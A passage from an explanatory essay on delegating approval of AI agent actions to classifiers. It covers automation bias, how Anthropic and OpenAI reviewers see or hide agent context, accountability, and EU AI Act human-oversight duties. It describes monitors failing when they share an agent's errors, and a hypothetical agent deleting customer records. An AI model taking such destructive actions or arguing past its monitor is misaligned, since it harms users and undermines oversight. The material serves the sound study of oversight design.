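People may get worse at decisions they rarely make. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disengaged after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots did not recognise that the plane had stalled. The EDPS attributes this partly to inadequate training and partly to reliance on automation. Similarly, a developer who approves three requests in 10,000 actions may not know the system well enough to handle an emergency.

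Permission prompts aren't good practice either, because nearly all the requests are harmless. Delegated approval makes real problems more common among the cases people see. In the worked example for auto mode, 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, compared with about 1 in 50 blocked actions. This should make dangerous actions easier to notice, although 1 in 50 is still close to the prevalence at which radiologists missed 30% of cancers.

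The remaining practice has to come from training. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias. It also suggests simulating problems during normal work, like the planted weapons in airport screening. Delegated approval frees plenty of time for this. If a developer saves an hour a day on prompts, a weekly ten-minute drill uses about 3% of the time saved.

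### When the judge makes the agent's mistakes

An AI judge may approve a bad action for the same reason that the agent proposed it, since models often share errors even when they come from different companies. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by giving its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but hiding the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad decision. When Anthropic added the hidden material in a test, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

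OpenAI, by contrast, says it gives its reviewer the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its private reasoning. This provides more context but also exposes the reviewer to more of the agent's own account. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer still helps because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. Separation removes that cause of error, but it won't help if both models mistake a customer database for a test copy.

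Human approval isn't fully independent of the classifier either. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% comes from only 6 refusals, but the difference suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. Fixed rules are more independent of the classifier than another model or a hurried person is. A rule that forbids deleting the customer database works regardless of how the models classify the command, as long as somebody thought to write the rule and it covers the command the agent uses.

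### Who is responsible

Suppose an agent in auto mode deletes a company's customer records. The user can say that the classifier allowed it, while Anthropic can point to its warning that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The employer may have chosen the mode for all its staff, or perhaps nobody chose it, because it is now the default for most interactive sessions.

Blaming the person who clicked "approve" may be unfair if they had to answer hundreds of prompts a day, even though individual approval makes responsibility look clearer. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The EDPS recommends asking why the organisation allowed an unmanageable number of alerts instead of why the operator missed one.

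A company can largely settle in advance who is accountable for an AI's decisions by naming someone to decide which actions the AI may approve, and by recording which rule, model or person allowed each action. The named person also needs the power to change the rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a narrow human override, in which a user can approve a single retry of one exact action that the AI reviewer denied. The reviewer then considers the action again and may still refuse if the security policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. In that case, the people who wrote the policy should answer for the refusal.

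### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Ordinary coding agents aren't on the list, but the same questions arise when an AI system sorts job applications and a person checks only the difficult ones. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

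- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The EU has postponed these duties. According to *Article 14: Human Oversight*, an online edition of the law, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices.

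Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so it seems to permit delegated approval if people can still oversee the system effectively. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

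Knowing about automation bias may not help much by itself, since a reviewer may still have no time to check each case properly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the deployer usually decides how many cases each person has to check in an hour.

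The EDPS shows how the legal authority to override an algorithm can fail in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support unemployed people received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS therefore recommends enough time for each review and protection for staff who overrule the system. For critical decisions, it suggests that two people judge the case independently. This doubles the human work, so it is much more practical if an AI has already settled the routine cases. But the EDPS insists that human oversight can't make a defective system acceptable.

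*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could show that a system has a stop button and a warning about bias, but not whether anyone would press the button in time.

Agreement rates don't establish this either. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The recommendations may have been good, or the officers may have stopped judging for themselves. An auditor could find out which by planting some wrong recommendations.
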